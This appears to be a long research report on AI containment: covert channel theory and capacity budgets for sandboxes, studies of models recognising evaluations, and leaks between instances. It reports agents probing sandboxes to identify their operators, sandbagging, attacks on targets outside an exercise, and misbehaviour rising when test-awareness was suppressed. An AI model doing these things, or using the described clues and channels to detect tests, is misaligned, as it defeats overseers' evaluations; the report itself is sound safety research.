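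Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three classes:

- Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can change and an outside program can examine. Files are the obvious case, but whether a file exists, or is locked, also counts.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill, which the owner has to see. The figures on the bill could encode the customer's data.
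- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how busy the service makes the machine.

Later writers use "covert channel" more widely, to include storage channels.

The note then describes rules meant to stop every leak. A confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Total isolation also forbids it to call any other program. This is enough to confine the program but is impractical, because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. The looser transitivity rule allows a confined program to call programs that the customer trusts, but any other program it calls must also be confined.

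The remaining two rules, masking and enforcement, deal with legitimate and covert channels. Masking lets the customer determine everything the service puts into these channels. Customers would therefore write their own bills, a seemingly absurd arrangement that Lampson compares to a purchase order, where the vendor publishes its prices, the buyer works out the total, and the vendor can turn down the job. Enforcement requires the operating system to make the service's behaviour match what the customer specified, for example by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk activity.

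All of these rules are hard to apply to agents. An agent with a memory file isn't memoryless, and agents call tools by definition. Transitivity is the most useful rule for a sandbox because it requires operators to either trust each tool or confine it too.

Lampson concedes that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his argument rests on the examples he could think of. He also notes that enforcement may take substantial resources. If a customer can tolerate some leakage, he suggests limiting the capacity of the covert channels, which takes fewer resources than closing them.

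### Lipner's virtual time

Two years later, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, by Steven Lipner of MITRE, traced covert channels to how the program and its author perceive time. Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarise the proposed remedy, which is to let each program see only a virtual time that depends on its own activities. For example, a clock that advanced by one tick for every thousand instructions the program ran would read the same on a busy machine as on an idle one.

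Lipner wasn't sure this could work, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. He thought operating systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the timing channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" and might be impossible where programs share physical hardware.

There is less reason to doubt that outside time can be kept from a contained model, because the model has no clock of its own. A language model doesn't experience the seconds between tokens. It gets the time from what the scaffolding puts in its context window and from the programs it runs, and operators control both. They lose some of that control once live data arrives, because a news page or an engineer's message often includes a date.

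Hiding timing signals by delaying results still slows the agent down. Suppose an agent's searches take between one and fifteen seconds, depending on how busy the server is, and the scaffolding reports an error after fifteen. The scaffolding can hide some of this variation by holding results back. One search's delay can reveal at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of different outcomes the agent could observe. The last column gives the time that 200 searches would take on a quiet day, when the server answers each one in a second.

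| When the agent gets the result | Possible outcomes | Most it can reveal per search | Time for 200 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, timed to the millisecond | About 14,000 | 13.8 bits | 3 min 20 s |
| At the next multiple of 5 seconds | 4 | 2 bits | 16 min 40 s |
| Always after 15 seconds | 2 | 1 bit | 50 min |

Rounding to five seconds removes most of the information and adds about thirteen minutes. The fixed delay removes one more bit and adds another half hour. The remaining bit indicates whether the search failed, which a longer delay can't hide.

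### Storage and timing

The common definitions of covert storage and timing channels come from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a storage channel as one in which one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another process reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its own use of system resources to change the response time another process observes. For example, a process could signal through a storage channel by filling a disk, or through a timing channel by slowing the disk down.

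Researchers disagree about whether storage and timing channels are fundamentally different. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a handbook for people applying the Orange Book, Gligor (1993) finds no fundamental difference in theory and keeps the two terms only for consistency. Every timing channel also relies on some stored state. It is a timing channel because the receiver compares that state with a clock, and replacing the clock with another stored signal turns it into a storage channel.

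In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a standard hard case, the moving arm of a disk drive. The arm's position is a stored state, but it also affects how soon the next request finishes. One researcher called this a timing channel with a storage exploitation, and Millen adds that perhaps it was a storage channel with a timing exploitation.

The disagreement matters in practice because an operator who removes a model's clocks may think that timing is dealt with, when the order in which two results arrive still reveals something about their timing. It seems safer to start from what the sandbox shares with the outside and classify the channels later, if needed.

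Gligor also favours a definition that depends on the security policy. A path between two programs is covert only if the policy forbids them to communicate, so a path that is covert on one system may be allowed on another. If operators don't mind a model knowing how busy a search server is, a response delay that reveals this is not a security problem. Operators need to decide what the model must not learn before anyone can usefully look for covert channels.

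Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is one way to look for covert channels. The analyst makes a row for each resource and a column for each basic operation, and marks whether the operation can read the resource, modify it or both. A storage channel is possible wherever one party can modify a resource and the other can detect the change. A timing channel also needs a time reference that both can use. For a sandbox's inbound channels, the suspicious resources are those that something outside can modify and the model can read. Millen says people liked this method better than the alternatives, partly because they could carry it out with little more than a list of commands, although he doesn't recommend working from so little.

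The matrix can get long because many resources are shared. An engineer writes on Multicians, a site about the Multics operating system, that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". If one process may have to wait because of what another is doing, the wait carries information. Closing such a channel means giving each process a fixed share of the resource, even when the process doesn't need it. To hide demand for the processor, for example, the scheduler would have to allocate time slots in advance, and some would go to waste.

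### Capacity and noise

Since closing every channel costs so much, engineers usually estimate how much each one can carry. If X is what the sender puts into a channel and Y is what the receiver observes, the capacity for each use of the channel is

C = max I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which Clarkson and Schneider also use to measure contamination. The maximum is over all possible choices of how often the sender uses each signal. Multiplying C by the number of uses per second gives a rate in bits per second, which security engineers often call bandwidth.

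The simplest case is a binary channel, which has only two signals. Suppose the receiver mistakes one for the other with probability p, whichever one the sender chose. The capacity is then

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, that the errors leave behind.

| Error rate p | Capacity per use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 11% | 0.50 bits |
| 25% | 0.19 bits |
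| 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 45% | 0.007 bits |
| 50% | 0 |

At an error rate of 50 per cent, the receiver does no better than guessing. Raising the error rate from 40 to 45 per cent halves the receiver's advantage over guessing and cuts the capacity to about a quarter, because near 50 per cent the capacity falls with the square of that advantage. Adding noise is therefore quite an efficient defence, but the capacity reaches zero only when the advantage does. Lampson similarly said that system load can carry information reliably however small the effect on it, as long as the effect isn't zero.

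An error rate of 40 per cent removes 97 per cent of a channel's capacity, so a colleague's stronger claim in the Multicians account, that noise is irrelevant to the bandwidth, goes too far. But defenders shouldn't count on noise they don't control. Gligor's guide, the *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, notes that other programs on a machine can reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75 per cent, but still requires analysts to calculate the maximum as if only the sender and receiver were running. Other programs may be idle when the channel is used. The guide also suggests adding the bandwidths of channels that run in parallel, which the Orange Book didn't require.

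Noise that the defender adds is more dependable. Millen describes "fuzzy time", in which the system randomly reports slightly wrong times, and a simpler setting that lengthens every request to the operating system by a chosen number of milliseconds. A long enough delay can make the channel's rate as low as the defender wants, but it slows the machine for everyone.

### What the Orange Book allowed

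The Orange Book's limits on covert channels are a compromise between secrecy and speed. It classes a channel above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and a system that can leak data as fast as a terminal prints it can hardly be called secure. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system should also be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect and deal with serious leaks.

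Developers seeking the higher security ratings had to search for storage channels to get a B2 and for timing channels as well to get a B3. The thresholds for channel rates were only guidance, as Millen points out. In a worked example from Gligor's guide, one storage channel in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, carries about 48 bits per second on an IBM personal computer of the time. That is far above the acceptable level, though below the level classed as "high".

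Millen thought the capacity figures were badly out of date. The terminals they referred to were teletypes, and channels that run at thousands of bits per second are nearly unavoidable in shared hardware. But even at the "acceptable" rate of 1 bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key, which may be the most valuable thing on the machine, would leak in under nine minutes.

### When the receiver is inside

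In almost all of this work, the covert channel carries a secret from inside the system to a receiver outside. Gligor gives one example in which the information travels inward. A company's accounts program has a high integrity level but contains hidden malicious code. An untrusted user, who isn't allowed to send the program anything, uses a covert channel to tell that code what to do, and the company prints cheques it shouldn't. Gligor therefore considers covert channel analysis just as important for integrity models as for secrecy.

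A contained model that its operators can't trust is in the position of the malicious code. A well-meaning model is much less exposed, because it isn't looking for hidden signals, and an attacker who wants to influence it would do better to plant readable text. Covert inbound channels therefore matter mostly when the model itself is the threat.

Many inbound signals have no deliberate sender. For example, a search server that slows down on Monday mornings may reveal the day to a model. Capacity is still an upper limit on the information such a signal carries, because it is the most that even a deliberate sender could get across, but the actual amount may be far smaller.

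Sandbox operators also have a big advantage over Lampson's customer, who had to rely on someone else's operating system. They own the machine, so they can mask the model's inputs by deciding when and in what form everything arrives. They can also run a sensitive job on its own hardware, which removes many shared resources at once but leaves some expensive equipment idle.

Moving data into a protected area can create a leak in the other direction. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Data Pump sends data reliably from less secret systems to more secret ones. To make delivery reliable, it acknowledges each message, but the timing of the acknowledgements can carry secrets back out. The Data Pump delays them at random, which reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. A sandbox that confirms each delivery has the same weakness, and one-way links avoid it by sending no confirmation.

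For a long time it was unclear whether anyone used covert channels outside the laboratory. In the classical case, an attacker has to plant a program, have it find and encode the secret, run a partner program at the same time, and keep this up long enough without setting off an alarm. Millen reports that at one workshop the cryptographer Bob Morris answered only "Yes" to the question of whether any malicious party had tried. No public case supports his answer, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

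OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that test agents in separate sandboxes could pass information to each other through shared resources. Engineers who worked on Multics already knew that such channels could exist. Most of OpenAI's tests gave the agents help, and most of the channels were slow and hard to use, as 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) explains. Because of that help, the tests mostly measured whether the agents could use a channel, not whether they would find one or want to use it.

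### A defender's budget

If a channel has a capacity of R bits per second and a job lasts T seconds, the channel can carry at most about R × T bits during the job. At 0.1 bits per second, a ten-hour job allows

0.1 × 36,000 = 3,600 bits = 450 bytes

The table applies the same calculation to each of the Orange Book's rates, counting six bytes to an English word.

| Rate | Orange Book guidance | Most that ten hours can carry | As plain text |
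|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this | 450,000 bytes | 75,000 words |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable below this in most settings | 4,500 bytes | 750 words |
| 0.1 bits per second | Auditable above this, where possible | 450 bytes | 75 words |

The 450 bytes are easily enough for a password, an address or a short instruction. Good compression could fit several times as many words into the same number of bits, but still not a software manual or a large program.

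Operators can also base the limit on the size of the message they want to keep out. A 128-bit key takes about 21 minutes to arrive at 0.1 bits per second. To stop a complete key from arriving during a ten-hour job, they would have to keep the rate below 128 / 36,000, or about 0.0036 bits per second. Alternatively, they could leave the rate at 0.1 bits per second and restart the sandbox from a clean copy every twenty minutes, when at most 120 bits have arrived. This applies Lampson's memoryless rule, and it fails if the model can leave notes for its next session. Restarting also discards the agent's unfinished work.

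A capacity budget covers only the channels that somebody has found. Ten channels at 0.1 bits per second carry 4,500 bytes in ten hours, but an analyst who knows about only three of them will calculate 1,350. Lampson admitted that nobody can be sure of listing every channel, so any such total may be too low.

A 450-byte limit on covert channels also achieves little if the agent is reading the web. An ordinary page contains more than that, and operators rarely know how the model could interpret each sentence. Limiting covert channels makes sense once the intended inputs are few and tightly controlled. Until then, effort is probably better spent on the documents the agent reads.

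### One bit can be enough

Capacity limits suit secrets that are valuable in bulk. If a spy needs a thousand pages, slowing the leak to a few words an hour is nearly as good as stopping it. But some information that operators want to keep from a model is very short. Whether the model is in a test or in real use is a single bit, which could arrive in ten seconds at 0.1 bits per second, the lowest rate in the Orange Book. Keeping the total leak below one bit over a ten-hour job would require a limit of about 0.00003 bits per second, which is 3,600 times stricter.

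Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is, and add a "small message criterion". *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those endangered only by a high, continuous rate of leakage. A sandbox may well be both, since a slow channel might pose no threat to its confidential files but still reveal the one fact that a test depends on.

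One problem is that capacity measures what a channel can carry in the long run. Some channels transfer a fixed amount of information and then cease to exist. Gligor's guide calls these transient and suggests that they matter only when the amount is large. Suppose a sandbox takes slightly longer to start when it is running a test, and behaves identically from then on. Averaged over a long job, the channel's rate is practically zero, but the model could learn in the first few seconds whether it is being tested.

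Getting below one bit doesn't fully solve the problem either, because part of a bit still improves a guess. If a test and real use are equally likely, and everything the model observes carries I bits about which one it is in, its error rate p must satisfy

1 − H(p) ≤ I

This is the same formula as for the binary channel, so the values in the earlier table apply. With half a bit, the model could be right 89 per cent of the time; with 0.19 bits, 75 per cent; and with 0.03 bits, 60 per cent.

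Capacity figures overstate safety even more when tests and real jobs are not equally likely. If only one job in a hundred is real, learning which kind a job is takes H(0.01), or about 0.08 bits on average, because the model would nearly always be right to guess "test". A limit of 0.1 bits per job would therefore let the model identify every real job, even though the limit sounds extremely strict. Average contamination figures hid the one dangerous web page in a thousand in the same way.

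Auditing is little help here. An administrator may spot a pattern in thousands of odd disk requests, but has no pattern to find in a single slow response, which looks like an ordinary delay.

For a yes-or-no secret, it is better to compare directly what the model observes in the two cases. Let μ(y) be the probability that it observes y in a test, and ν(y) the probability that it observes y in real use. The difference between them is

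d = ½ Σ |μ(y) − ν(y)|

which is the quantity that Garby and colleagues limit in their theorem about LLMbda. At even odds, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + d/2. If d is zero, the model can't do better than chance, and the sandbox satisfies noninterference for that secret. If the delay of each search has a d of 0.001, and the delays are independent, then 200 searches together have a d of at most 0.2, and the model can be right at most 60 per cent of the time.

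To detect a d as small as 0.001 in search delays, operators would need something like a million searches from tests and a million from real jobs. They could more easily make the two cases alike by running both on the same machines, through the same tools and at the same times of day, so that any delays come from the same source.

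## What a contained model can learn about its surroundings

A search delay is a faint clue to whether a model is in a test. Most sandboxes contain much clearer clues in settings, file names, dates and messages that people wrote for other reasons.

### The OpenClaw experiment

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much an agent could piece together from such material. According to *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI put OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and prompted it to find out as much as it could about how and why AISI had deployed it. At first the sandbox blocked all outside network access, apart from internal relays connecting the agent to language models.

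OpenClaw identified AISI by name, along with the cloud provider, the hardware and the full name of an employee who was operating it. It also worked out how the platform routed and authenticated its requests to language models. A single query returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, and the agent used these to build an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes.

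AISI tightened the sandbox after each round of prompting, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It also knew from its training what AISI does, so finding the institute's name helped it conclude that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

AISI had asked the agent to look, so the experiment shows that an agent can investigate its surroundings but not whether it would do so unprompted. An agent with an ordinary coding job might never open most of these settings, though it could still come across a server's name in an error message. Anthropic tests the inclination to look separately, by scoring how often a model probes its sandbox, permissions or network for no reason connected to its task. It found that Mythos 5.1 did so slightly less than Opus 5.

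AISI still gives two reasons to worry about this ability. Many of its tests let agents use outside services, so an agent could include an employee's name or infrastructure details in a request, either because of a prompt injection or through its own reasoning. An agent that knows it is being tested may also behave differently, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

### Asking the model

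Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. An early sign came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus pointed out an out-of-place sentence in a long document and suggested that someone had put it there as a joke or to check its attention. Researchers now measure this ability by asking models directly, reading their reasoning, or examining their internal activity.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources, showed them to nine leading models, and asked whether each transcript came from a test.

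They reported the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one:

A = P(S_test > S_real) + ½ P(S_test = S_real)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC can be converted into a minimum success rate. If tests and real use are equally common, some cut-off score must classify at least

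1 − √((1 − A)/2)

of the transcripts correctly, which is 71 per cent for 0.83 and 84 per cent for 0.95.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method, using 20 possible questions and 746 transcripts, including some from recent benchmarks that developers report in their system cards. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance and cost on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions separately for each model, because a fixed set understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

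The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Scores in that range mean a model can be correct at least 65 to 77 per cent of the time when both answers are equally likely. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. None of the 12 is among today's strongest models, which would probably score higher.

Two findings suggest treating such numbers with care. All the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. The scores also depended heavily on how the question was worded. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the transcript, but did so about nine times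 in ten when asked about the transcript's origin.

Li and colleagues think that asking a model whether it is being tested gives an upper limit on what it would notice by itself, since the question suggests a test. This assumes the model answers honestly, but it could deliberately answer wrongly to hide its awareness. Li and colleagues know of no work that has tested for this.

### Reading the reasoning

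Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can search that text for remarks about being tested. Unlike asking the model directly, this doesn't suggest the idea to it. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of one set of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains more recent figures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had new models take the next turn. Separately, Apollo built six environments to provoke deception or sabotage and ran Astra in them. The table lists how often a model's reasoning showed awareness of a test.

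| Setting | Model | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original staff sessions | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed staff sessions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed staff sessions | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

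The 0.76 per cent figure shows that models sometimes suspect a test when they are doing real work. It came from a mixture of models, so it isn't an exact baseline for Astra.

These rates are lower limits because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its output. They also depend on how much a model writes, and models that do no visible reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time.

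### Probing internal activity

A probe looks for awareness in the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six models with openly available weights. They started with 16 pairs of prompts, which differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user (x⁺) or an AI evaluator (x⁻). If a(x) is the list of numbers that one layer of the model produces at the end of prompt x, the average difference is

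v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

and the probe's score for a new prompt is

s(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖

A high score means that the model's activity resembles its activity with a real user. Heidari and colleagues tried the probes on real chats and on questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probes separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 on at least one layer. But the chats and the benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so the probes may be partly detecting those differences.

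For each model, at least 93.9 per cent of 3,000 answers to the benchmark showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the answer would show one. But when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the "evaluator" side, the model mentioned tests more often, so the internal signal can affect what a model writes.

Models from one family, Olmo, already had some of this signal before being trained to act as assistants, and it grew stronger in the first stage of that training. Developers therefore probably couldn't remove evaluation awareness just by changing the last steps of training.

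### When the measures disagree

In June 2026 Anthropic compared several measures of whether Mythos 5 recognised that it was being tested. It used probes and a tool that translates the model's internal activity into written descriptions, and it asked the model afterwards how likely the session was to be artificial. All of these measures distinguished tests from real sessions, and all rose as the test scenarios became more suspicious. But they agreed only weakly on which tests the model had recognised. They may detect different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy.

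A test of Mythos 5.1 shows why reading a model's visible reasoning is not enough to know what it has inferred about its surroundings. The test simulated many months of conversation with a user who became heavily dependent on the model, and the conversation contained no mention of a test or a grader. According to Anthropic, translations of the model's internal activity nevertheless described the conversation as a graded exercise, long before the model briefly raised the idea in its visible reasoning. The model behaved well throughout, declining to make major life decisions for the user and suggesting friends and a therapist.

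### Dates, clocks and old documents

A model can compare any date it finds with what it learned in training. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1, and published the model's system card on 1 September. Suppose the model finds a computer clock showing March 2026. The model can't have been in use then, because its training data includes events from May. The clock may just be wrong, but a recording or a simulation is more likely.

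A date in August, before the model's release, would be possible but still informative, because at that stage a model is mostly in training, in tests or working for its developer's own staff. A date in November, after release, is much less informative because it is compatible with both a test and real use. A plausible date is therefore only weak evidence of real use, though an impossible one is strong evidence of a test.

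The age of files can also help a model judge whether it is in a test. On an office computer, files have built up over years and somebody changed a few of them this morning. In a test sandbox, every file may be ten minutes old, or the newest may be as old as the benchmark. A model can tell that a coding task is old if it remembers from training how the software's developers fixed the bug.

Weak clues add up. If they are independent of each other, the odds that the model is in a test are

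odds(test | clues) = odds(test) × Πᵢ [P(clueᵢ | test) / P(clueᵢ | real use)]

Suppose one session in a hundred is a test, so the odds of a test start at 1 to 99, and the model notices three clues that are each five times as common in tests. The odds become 125 to 99, or a probability of about 56 per cent. A fourth such clue raises it to 86 per cent. The true figures would be lower because real clues overlap. For example, an old clock and old files may both come from the same saved copy of a computer. A model also has to notice the clues and think to combine them.

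Operators can set the clock to a believable date, but every log, file and web page then has to agree with it. Keeping them consistent is easy in a small, closed sandbox but very hard in one that receives live data. Response times may also reveal information about the surroundings, as in other timing channels.

### What operator messages give away

Operators often reveal that a model is being tested without saying so. If a message sets a limit of 200 steps and asks for the answer on a single line in a fixed format, a program will probably check it. Messages that arrive only on weekdays between nine and five suggest that a person is supervising, and may indicate that person's time zone. A nickname or a project code may be enough to identify a team.

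Anthropic measured Mythos 5's internal awareness mainly while the model was writing, but notes that it was higher while the model was reading system prompts and user messages. One would expect this if much of the evidence is in the messages people write.

The framing, even a single line of instructions, could also undo most of the effect of a realistic task. GDPval, one of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, consists of the kind of work that professionals do for pay. On many of its transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to judge by the task itself, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of an evaluation as decisive.

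Telling a model less is not always better, though. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and checked whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. OpenAI reports that it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. A model can learn something about its operators' worries from a clear prohibition, but in this case the reduction in attacks was well worth that disclosure.

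### The case for removing clues

The simplest response is to remove every detail the task doesn't require. This helps even if the model still recognises the test, because an agent can't pass on an employee's name it never received, and attacking a system is harder without knowing how it works. It also protects against outside attackers, who can use a prompt injection to make a well-meaning agent repeat whatever it has seen.

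Removing information works less well as a way of hiding a test. OpenClaw kept recovering information that AISI thought it had removed. AISI also points out that an empty environment can signal a test. Real computers are full of half-finished drafts and other people's files, so a machine that contains only one task and the tools to do it looks like a test.

An empty sandbox is a clue only because real work usually happens somewhere else. If a company ran its agents' real jobs in the same bare sandbox, the ratio in the formula would be close to 1 and the model would learn almost nothing from the emptiness. This would work for jobs that need few files, such as checking a proof, but not for answering a company's email.

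### The case for adding realism

Developers can instead fill the sandbox with realistic material, which measurably reduces the model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic compared three kinds of test for Mythos 5: tests derived from its staff's real coding sessions, tests with invented scenarios on a real computer, and tests simulated entirely by another model. Awareness was lowest in the tests based on real sessions. Probe readings for these tests were about the same as for real use, but the other two measures still showed markedly more awareness in the tests.

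Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations up to one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Rates of evaluation awareness were close to those in real traffic and far below those in traditional tests. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports from OpenAI's materials that GPT-5.2 recognised the traditional tests as tests 99.72 per cent of the time.

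The replays also predicted behaviour better. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. This doesn't prove that lower awareness was responsible, because the replayed conversations were also more typical of what users ask.

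Agents are harder to test this way, because their tools have to respond convincingly. In the Codex replays, a language model simulated the tools. OpenAI then showed another model pairs of sessions, one original and one replayed with Astra, and asked which was real. It picked the replay as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning in the replays showed awareness of a test much more often than the reasoning in the original sessions.

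Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors in predicting GPT-5.4's behaviour came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, rather than from using conversations with an older model. Their worst prediction was off by a factor of 21, but with a perfect environment the worst would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For that kind of test, improving the simulated tools seems more useful than using newer conversations.

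### What realistic data brings in

Making a sandbox realistic means putting back much of the information a cautious operator would remove. A convincing copy of a company's computer contains colleagues' names, descriptions of internal systems, and perhaps working passwords. In OpenAI's replays, Astra received fewer flags for misbehaviour overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more for searching for credentials. If any credentials in a sandbox are genuine, testing whether the model will misuse them creates a real risk.

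Privacy also limits how realistic the tests can be. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they removed identifying details. They also left out business accounts and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file, so the tests represent only part of real use. A public collection of chats gave weaker but informative predictions, so outside researchers can use the method without access to private data.

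Some dangerous situations look suspicious however realistic their details are. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that finds a note in its sandbox, left by an earlier copy of itself, about ways to undermine the sandbox's security. Anthropic argues that this may not matter if a model would be just as suspicious in a real situation. But if some real emergencies don't arouse suspicion, tests of them shouldn't either. Anthropic can't yet tell whether real situations would arouse as much suspicion as the tests, because it has no reliable collection of comparable real cases.

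It seems best to decide separately about identity and realism. A test of an office agent needs a busy inbox, but the inbox doesn't have to belong to a real employee, and the passwords in it don't have to work. Invented details take effort to keep consistent, and a model may see through them, but that is a smaller problem than a model that has learned the layout of a real network. (Offline replicas apply the same idea to websites and services.)

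### How far awareness changes behaviour

There is now strong evidence that models can often recognise tests. It is much less clear how often this changes what they do, or in which direction. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks its actions will have no real consequences.

The most direct evidence comes from suppressing a model's awareness of being tested or observed and then examining its behaviour. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 in 200 test scenarios, weakening three internal signals connected with tests or observation. One of these signals, derived from examples of agents that behave differently when nobody is watching, had a clear effect. When it was weakened, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, mostly by accepting authorisation claims it couldn't verify and going ahead without required approvals. It often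 still noticed the problem in its reasoning but carried on.

This suggests that the model's good behaviour depends partly on believing it is in a test. But Anthropic also weakened five irrelevant signals, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Weakening these increased misbehaviour by similar or smaller amounts, so part of the effect may come from interfering with the model at all. Weakening the other two test-related signals had smaller and less consistent effects.

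In the Codex replays, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Visible awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement, although awareness that didn't show in its reasoning still could.

Sandbagging also seems rare so far, at least in forms that leave a trace. Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of Mythos 5's dangerous capabilities, and staff read the nine that looked even slightly suspicious. In two of these, a version of the model without its usual safety training had decided not to try too hard on part of a harmful task. Such a review might miss a model that underperformed without writing about it. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

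Apollo, an outside evaluator, thinks that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra are not substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned, because Astra had high awareness of being tested and Apollo had only a short time for testing. Heidari and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a leading model spoke of being in a test so often that its outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment. Both positions are reasonable, because a safety test that the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, even if nobody can show that recognition changed the result.

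Bad behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. In AISI's cybersecurity challenges, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. AISI doesn't yet know how much these thoughts affected Astra's actions.

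But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers said that real parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside the limits of their task. More realistic tests could make this mistake more common, since a model that has learned to expect convincing fakes may doubt real systems. Anthropic now measures how often a model does something seriously harmful after deciding that its situation isn't real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were significantly less likely to do so than Mythos 5, which suggests that developers can make models behave more carefully without hiding the possibility that they are being tested.

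## Coordination between separate instances through shared data

A model that explores its surroundings may also come across the work of other instances, which are separately running copies of the same or a different model. Operators often run many instances at once, each in its own sandbox, and count on them to work independently. Separate sandboxes isolate the instances only if no instance can read anything that another can write.

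### What isolation requires

Let Wᵢ be everything that instance i can change, and Rⱼ everything that instance j can observe. For i to have no direct influence on j,

Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅

which means that the two sets have nothing in common. This has to hold for every pair of instances, in both directions, and it has to take account of go-betweens. If one instance writes to a log, and a maintenance program copies the log into a folder that another instance reads, information gets across even though the two share no files. In terms of noninterference, deleting everything i does must leave everything j sees unchanged. The instances don't have to run at the same time either, since a file left over from Monday's run can be input on Tuesday.

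If 1,000 instances can all read and write one store, each can pass information to the other 999, which makes 999,000 one-way links. Read-only access would remove all of these links, but stronger sandboxes would remove none, because every instance has permission to use the store.

Shared memory can link people's sessions without anyone intending it. Suppose hospital staff share an agent that queries a database. One of them asks how many patients came last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the exchange. When a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the stored definition and gives a wrong number with no sign of the error.

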